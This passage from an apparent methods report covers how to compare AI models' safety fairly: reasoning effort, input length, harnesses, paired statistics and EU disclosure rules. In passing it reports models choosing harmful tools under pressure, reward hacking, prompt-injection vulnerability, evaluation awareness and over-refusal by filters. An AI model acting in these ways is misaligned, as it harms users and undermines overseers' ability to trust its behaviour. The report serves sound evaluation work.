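These tests measure ability, as METR's time horizon does, but fallback would distort a safety test more, because the filters are meant to catch harmful requests. Through the API, Vals AI got refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Fable 5 would therefore score almost perfectly on a test of harmful requests in those fields and very poorly on a test of harmless ones, and neither score would show how the model itself responds. In Claude Code, the same tests would largely measure Opus 4.8's responses.

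Fable 5.2 still hands some requests to Opus 4.8, so if any of Gray Swan's scenarios set off its filters, its place in the tracker might partly reflect the older model. Anthropic can avoid this problem in its own cards by testing Mythos, but it didn't release Mythos 5 to the public. Outside testers can at least report the share of answers that came from another model, along with the test date, since Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time.

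A safeguard can also keep a model out of a ranking. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let the company keep their prompts for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test with secret questions, declined to test the model on those terms.

### How far rankings agree

Rankings agree most where the differences between models are large. GPT-5.2 came first on all four of Ma and colleagues' text tests. The open-weight models from Nvidia, Moonshot and Z.ai did poorly on reward hacking, and Nvidia's and Moonshot's were also among the most vulnerable to prompt injection. Rankings in the middle depend much more on the choice of benchmark. Google's Gemini 4 models were the most resistant to prompt injection but trailed several OpenAI and Anthropic models on reward hacking. This fits Gringras's estimate that only about a quarter of the variation in average safety scores among the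 models he tested would carry over to other tests.

Buyers should therefore start from the benchmark closest to their intended use. Prompt-injection results matter most for an agent that reads email from strangers, while reward-hacking results matter more for one that works unsupervised on code. Averaging the two would hide the difference between them. A public ranking can support little more than a shortlist, because the buyer's own system prompt, filters and effort level may change the order.

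A buyer also needs to know whether a model ranks high because it refuses too many requests. The new Artificial Analysis Safety Index includes both harmful and legitimate requests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. Nvidia and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, wrote the list of risks that the index uses, so the choice of risks deserves the same scrutiny as Gray Swan's work with Nvidia.

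Even a stable ranking can hide how badly all the models behave. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes PropensityBench, in which an agent's safe method keeps failing while a harmful shortcut works. The researchers gave the dangerous tool either a name that made the harm obvious or an innocent one, and told the agent about the consequences in both cases.

| Model | Obvious name | Innocent name |
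|---|---|---|
| o3 | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 15.8% | 59.3% |

The percentages show how often each model chose the harmful tool. The o3 figures come from runs under maximum pressure, and the others appear to as well. Renaming the tool left the ranking unchanged but made every model's rate almost four times as high. Without pressure, o3's rate was 2.2%. A buyer who looked only at the ranking would correctly pick o3 from these three but wouldn't learn that it can choose the harmful tool in two of five runs.

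## Methods for making a comparison fair

Which settings make a comparison fair depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Evaluators should therefore write down the claim before they choose an effort level, input length or harness.

### Three kinds of claim

The playbook that OpenAI published in May 2026 separates three kinds of claim and recommends a harness for each.

| Claim | What it asserts | Recommended harness |
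|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation | The model can do this kind of task | The strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably have |
| Controlled comparison | One model outperforms another under the same conditions | One shared harness, or a fixed set chosen in advance |
| Safeguard robustness | The safeguards withstand this kind of attacker | The strongest credible attack within a stated budget |

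Testing both models in the same harness supports a comparison, but the results can understate what either model can do. If each model runs in a harness tuned for it, OpenAI advises evaluators to call the result a comparison of systems.

For capability claims, OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost per success. In a hypothetical example, a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts at $10 each costs $200 per success, and one that succeeds in 50% of attempts at $150 each costs $300. The model with the lower success rate is cheaper for an attacker who can keep trying and tell when an attempt has worked.

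A safeguard test needs a budget that fits the attacker. OpenAI warns that too small a budget can hide a serious weakness and too large a budget can exaggerate it. Giving attackers equal time and tools allows a fairer comparison of two models than reusing identical prompts, which favour whichever model the attackers didn't write them against.

OpenAI doesn't try to settle how outsiders should test propensities. Until somebody does, a reasonable approach is to run each model at its default setting in the harness its users have, then repeat the test at other effort levels to see whether the behaviour changes.

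OpenAI has an interest in these rules because its models are among those being compared. For coding agents, it suggests its own Codex CLI as a possible shared harness. Codex is open source, so others can inspect it, but it may still suit OpenAI's models better than a competitor's. A similar problem occurred in 2025, when Anthropic's harness caused tool errors in OpenAI's models. Running both models in each company's harness would show how much the choice of harness affects the results.

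Government bodies draw a similar distinction between comparison and elicitation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It advises evaluators always to score answers the same way, but to standardise prompts and reasoning settings only as far as the goal requires. A model's score on a prompt that works badly for it is weak evidence of what it can do. The guide mainly covers capability tests and leaves out propensity, safeguard and agent tests, so it doesn't settle how to run many of the comparisons that matter most for safety.

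### Matching reasoning settings

Suppose an evaluator tests two invented models on the same harmful requests at three effort levels.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, failure rate | 12% (default) | 5% | 3% |
| Model B, failure rate | 6% | 6% (default) | 6% |
| Model A, average tokens | 1,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Model B, average tokens | 500 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

Which model is safer depends on the matching rule:

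| Matching rule | A fails | B fails | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label: low | 12% | 6% | B |
| Same label: medium | 5% | 6% | A |
| Default against default | 12% | 6% | B |
| Equal tokens: 4,000 | 5% | 6% | A |
| Highest effort | 3% | 6% | A |
| Worst case | 12% | 6% | B |

Matching reasoning settings by label is simple, and anyone can repeat it. It works best within one developer's range, although a label's meaning can change between versions. It works much less well across developers. In the robot experiment by Xu and colleagues, average response times at settings labeled "high" differed eightfold between models.

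Comparing models at their default settings shows what people get if they never change the settings, so it is a good rule for consumer products. But a developer can change the result without changing the model. If A's developer raised the default to medium, A's failure rate would fall from 12% to 5% and A would rank first. Users would be safer, so the new score would be correct for the product, but the improvement would not come from better training.

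Matching by tokens controls how much the models write while reasoning, which helps researchers separate the quality of the reasoning from its quantity. Evaluators usually can't set the number of tokens exactly, so they run several effort levels and look for points where average use coincides, as A at medium and B at high do here. They also have to choose the token count at which to compare the models, and this can change which one appears safer. If A's failure rate falls evenly with each doubling of tokens between low and medium effort, B is safer below about 3,300 tokens and A is safer above. Equal token counts don't mean equal computation, because a large model uses more computation per token than a small one.

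Matching models by cost suits buyers and attackers, who both have limited money. But prices change for reasons unrelated to safety, and a price cut could reverse the ranking. If A's tokens cost four times as much as B's, A at low effort costs the same as B at high effort, and B is safer, at 6% compared with A's 12%. If A's tokens cost a third as much as B's, the two cost the same at high effort, and A is safer, at 3% compared with B's 6%.

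Running both models at their highest effort suits tests of dangerous capability, because a low score caused by weak settings gives false reassurance. Propensity tests run this way are a poor guide to ordinary use, since few people may choose that level. The highest effort may also make models more likely to recognise the test, as Apollo Research found with GPT-6 Astra.

The worst-case rule compares models at the setting where each fails most. It suits products that let the user choose the effort level, because an attacker will look for the weakest one. However, it penalises models that offer more settings, since the worst of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. If model B truly fails on 6% of requests at all three levels, and the evaluator tests 1,000 separate requests at each, the highest measured rate will average about 6.6%. The evaluator can remove this bias by using one set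 of requests to find the worst setting and another to measure the failure rate there.

Weighting by use gives the failure rate across the requests people actually send. In the example, A is safer only when low effort accounts for less than a quarter of use, assuming the other requests are split equally between medium and high. But developers hold the usage data and seldom publish it. An average can also hide a dangerous minority of uses, such as long agent tasks at high effort.

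Buyers should usually start by comparing models at the settings they will use. A regulator worried about misuse should look at how safeguards perform in the worst case and test dangerous capabilities at the highest reasoning effort. Matching models by number of tokens is useful for research but is rarely the right basis for choosing a product.

### Matching input lengths

Input length requires a similar choice. In another invented example, model C has a context window of 200,000 tokens and model D has a context window of 1,000,000 tokens.

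| Input length | C fails | D fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 4% | 5% |
| 100,000 tokens | 6% | 5% |
| 180,000 tokens | 9% | 6% |
| 900,000 tokens | Does not fit | 14% |

An evaluator who tests both models at equal input lengths, up to the limit of the smaller window, finds that C is safer on short inputs and D is safer on long ones. This is the cleanest comparison of the models, but it leaves most of D's window untested. If the evaluator instead fills 90% of each window, the results are 9% for C and 14% for D, so C looks safer, although D had to handle five times as much text.

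Failure rates weighted by the lengths of users' actual requests are more relevant to a buyer. If 95% of requests have about 10,000 tokens, 4% have 100,000 and 1% have 180,000, C fails on 4.1% and D on 5.0%. For a document-review service where the shares are 20%, 50% and 30%, C fails on 6.5% and D on 5.3%. The evaluator needs to use the same shares for both models, because with each model's own traffic, D might look worse only because its users send longer documents.

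C cannot accept 900,000 tokens, so the evaluator should leave that test out of C's failure rate and report the limit separately, because it is neither a safe answer nor a failure. If the buyer's software would split or summarise the document for C, the evaluator can test C that way and call it a comparison of systems.

### Curves instead of single scores

A single score does little harm if one model is safer at every effort level, token count and input length, because every matching rule then gives the same ranking. If the ranking changes across these settings, evaluators should publish the whole curve. For A and B, the curve shows that B is safer at low effort and A may be safer above about 3,300 tokens, which averaging each model's results over the three levels would hide.

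The clearest plot has the failure rate on the vertical axis and tokens used or cost on the horizontal axis, with each effort level marked. A buyer can then find the level they intend to use, and a researcher can compare the models at equal token counts. Each curve needs at least three effort levels, because the failure rate may be lowest at a middle one. In the robot test, GPT-5.6 Sol had its fewest collisions at medium effort, which a test at only low and maximum effort would have missed.

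### Separating differences from chance

#### Paired items

Every model should answer the same items, because some items are much harder than others and a model that happened to get the easier ones would look safer. Shared items also allow a paired comparison. Let b be the number of items on which only one model, say A, behaves safely, and c the number on which only B does. With n items in total, A's lead is (b − c)/n. Items on which both models behave safely, or both fail, don't affect the lead. The standard error, which measures how much the lead would typically vary by chance, is

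SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With n = 1,000, b = 40 and c = 20, the lead is 2.0 points and the standard error is 0.77 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 0.5 to 3.5 points. A is probably safer on this kind of item, but its lead could be very small.

If both models behaved safely on 920 of those items and both failed on 20, testing them on separate sets of 1,000 items would give a standard error of 0.97 points. The evaluator would need about 60% more items to match the precision of the paired design.

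A larger test is needed to distinguish the one-point gap between A and B at 4,000 tokens from zero. If the models disagree on 6% of items, the test needs at least about 2,300 items for the interval around a measured one-point gap to exclude zero.

The formula assumes items are independent. In OpenAI's 2025 jailbreak test, the roughly 1,200 attempts per model were disguised versions of only 60 questions. If results for versions of the same question had a correlation of 0.2, those attempts would provide about as much information as 250 independent ones. An evaluator can account for this correlation by averaging the results for each question and treating each question as one item.

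#### Repeated runs

A model can answer the same item differently from run to run. The International Network notes that some variation remains even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider groups requests on its servers, and recommends several runs per item. For a paired comparison, the evaluator can then average each model's results on each item and calculate the standard error from the differences between those averages.

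The value of repeated runs depends on what the score is meant to represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes performance on a benchmark's exact questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST found that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of questions.

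Adding new items is usually a better use of money than running the same items many times. Suppose a model fails on 6% of 1,000 items, and half the variance in its results comes from differences between items and half from variation between runs on the same item. Repeats reduce only the second half. The standard error of the estimated failure rate for the wider population of items is 0.75 percentage points with one run per item and 0.58 with five. Even unlimited repeats would reduce it only to 0.53, which the evaluator could also reach by running 2,000 different items once each. Repeats are more useful when the benchmark is fixed or when the evaluator needs to know how often a model fails on one dangerous request.

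NIST suggests a statistical model that estimates both sources of variation and the difficulty of each question. NIST tried the method on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks and found that it often gave narrower intervals. The method needs more assumptions about the data than a simple average, so evaluators should check that the two give roughly the same results.

With few runs, even a perfect score is an imprecise estimate of a model's success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in all 12 runs, but a model with a true success rate of only 78% would also succeed in all 12 about one time in 20. Twelve runs can be enough to show that an attack is feasible, but are too few to rank two models that both nearly always succeed.

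#### Testing whether the setting changes the gap

Model and setting interact when the gap between two models changes with the setting. In the example, raising effort from low to high reduces A's failure rate by 9 points and leaves B's unchanged, so the interaction is 9 points. For each shared item, the evaluator can subtract B's change from A's, then average these differences across items and calculate the standard error of that average.

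Comparing significance tests at two effort levels does not show whether effort changes the gap between two models. Suppose one model leads another by 3.0 points at low effort and 1.2 points at high effort, each with a margin of 1.4. Only the lead at low effort is statistically significant, but the lead changes by 1.8 points, with a margin of 2.0 if the errors at the two levels are independent, so chance could explain the change. If all four sets of results are about equally noisy and independent, detecting a change in the gap between settings (an interaction) takes about twice as many items as detecting a gap of the same size at one setting.

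An average across models can't replace this test, because opposite changes can cancel out, as they did for sycophancy in Gringras's study.

#### Equivalence margins

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two models are equally safe, because a small test may miss a large gap. To claim equivalence, the evaluator chooses the largest difference that would be unimportant, then checks that the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. The usual 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 3.3 points in the paired example, so the evaluator can't claim the models are equivalent within 2 points.

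A statistically significant difference can be unimportant. For example, the small loss under ReAct in Gringras's study was significant in his full sample but within his 2-point margin. That margin seems reasonable for an average over tests of bias and misconceptions, but it is too wide for rare and serious harms. Two models that fail on 0.5% and 2% of requests about biological weapons differ by only 1.5 points, although one fails four times as often.

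Narrower equivalence margins require more test items. If two models are truly equal and disagree on 6% of items, the evaluator needs about 1,300 items for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points, and about 5,100 for the same chance of showing it within 1 point.

Evaluators need to fix the margin, matching rule and scoring method before they see the results. Otherwise they could try several of each and publish the most convenient result. Gringras listed 29 analytic choices in advance and repeated his main analysis under 18 combinations of three of them. He also found that identifying refusals by keywords instead of with a language model would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings.

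### The cost of testing every combination

A full grid tests every combination of settings. With three effort levels, three input lengths and two harnesses, each model has 18 configurations. Running 1,000 items three times in each configuration takes 54,000 runs per model, or 216,000 for four models. That is more than three times the size of Gringras's main study, which didn't vary reasoning effort.

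Long inputs account for most of the cost. At $8 per million input tokens, Fable 5.2's list price, and with one call per run, the grid would cost one model's evaluator about this much, excluding output:

| Input length | Full grid | Grid with fewer long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | $288 | $288 |
| 20,000 tokens | $2,880 | $2,880 |
| 200,000 tokens | $28,800 | $2,880 |
| Total | $31,968 | $6,048 |

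The cheaper version uses only 100 items at the longest length and saves 81%. Its standard error at that length is about three times as large, so it would be much less useful for ranking two models with similar scores, though it would still reveal a collapse in safety.

Evaluators can also test fewer configurations. Changing one setting at a time from a common baseline needs 6 configurations instead of 18, but it misses interactions. This is a serious gap, since Fu and colleagues found that reasoning effort mattered more when inputs were long. Testing every combination of the lowest and highest values of each setting needs 8 configurations and detects interactions, but it misses anything unusual at intermediate values. Testing a carefully chosen 4 of those 8 reduces the work further, but it can't separate the effect of reasoning effort from an interaction between input length and harness.

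For most evaluators, a staged design is the best compromise. They could run the 8 extreme combinations on a few hundred items, then add middle settings and more items where the models' scores are close or their ranking seems to reverse between settings. The final estimates need fresh items, because some of the gaps found in the first stage will have been large by chance.

Fresh items are scarce, however. As a rough starting point, the International Network suggests using 70% to 80% of items for tuning prompts and settings and 20% to 30% for the final result. If an evaluator kept 250 of 1,000 items for the final result and the models disagreed at the same rates as in the paired example, the 2-point lead would have an interval from about −1 to 5 points, and the evaluator could no longer tell which model was safer. The Network also says that the absolute number of items matters more than the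 percentages, and a comparison that needs little tuning can keep far more for the final test. It leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation are good practice.

### What official bodies ask evaluators to disclose

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains some of the most detailed official requirements for developers. It is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

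Signatories to the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most advanced models, agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation so that tests don't understate a model's capabilities or propensities. For example, they can adapt test-time compute (the computation a model uses while answering) or change the harness or tools. The elicitation must at least match both what relevant attackers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. These conditions will often call for different settings, such as maximum effort for a skilled attacker and the default for an ordinary customer, so one score will seldom satisfy both.

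Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office a report that describes how they elicited the model and how its scores compare across versions and evaluation settings. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The public may get much less, because the Code requires signatories to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

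A new effort level could require an update to this report. The Future of Life Institute's online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter* lists an increase in inference compute among the changes that can undermine the original safety case. If a developer added a "max" setting that made a released model materially more capable, it would probably have to reassess the risks before offering that setting in the EU.

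Careful comparison also matters under the Code because signatories don't have to arrange independent external testing for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". To qualify, the model must, among other conditions, score no higher than an accepted reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a "negligible margin of error". The Code doesn't quantify this margin or explicitly require equal reasoning effort, so a model could qualify because its developer ran it at a lower effort level than the reference model. The elicitation rules should prevent this if developers follow them, and the Code also asks for a safety margin to cover measurement error.

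Refusals could lower a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore recommends that developers prompt models consistently and distinguish refusals from inability when comparing a new model with an earlier one.

Developers' early disclosures about elicitation were uneven. The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security* compares what eight developers reported. Anthropic described extended thinking and flexible token limits for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while OpenAI's examples for GPT-5 involved repeated attempts. Both count as adapting test-time compute, but they change different settings. The comparison found no mention of elicitation for Meta, xAI or the three Chinese developers. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) found in *What do model reports say about their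 ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that even the more detailed model reports from spring 2025 lacked full elicitation details.

Official guidance became more specific in 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft of voluntary practices that NIST opened for comment in January. The International Network built on that draft in its July guide, where it asks evaluators to set reasoning effort to fit the evaluation's objective and report it alongside results. It also asks them to record which company serves the model, because another provider can run the same model with a different context length or lower numerical precision.

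In its playbook, OpenAI asks outside evaluators for similar details, including the reasoning setting, harness, safeguards and budget. But its own card for GPT-6 Astra, published four months later, doesn't give the reasoning effort for its main content-safety test.

A report that compares two models should state at least:

- the claim, the matching rule and any equivalence margin, and whether the evaluator fixed them in advance
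- each model's exact version, provider and test date
- the thinking mode and effort level for every score, with the average number of tokens used
- the input lengths, the harness and system prompt, any compaction, and the limits on tokens and attempts
- which safeguards were on, and how many answers came from a fallback model
- the grader and its version, and how well it agreed with human judgments
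- the number of items and runs, the counts b and c, and a confidence interval for the difference
- results on harmless requests, and any signs of reward hacking, leaked answers or evaluation awareness
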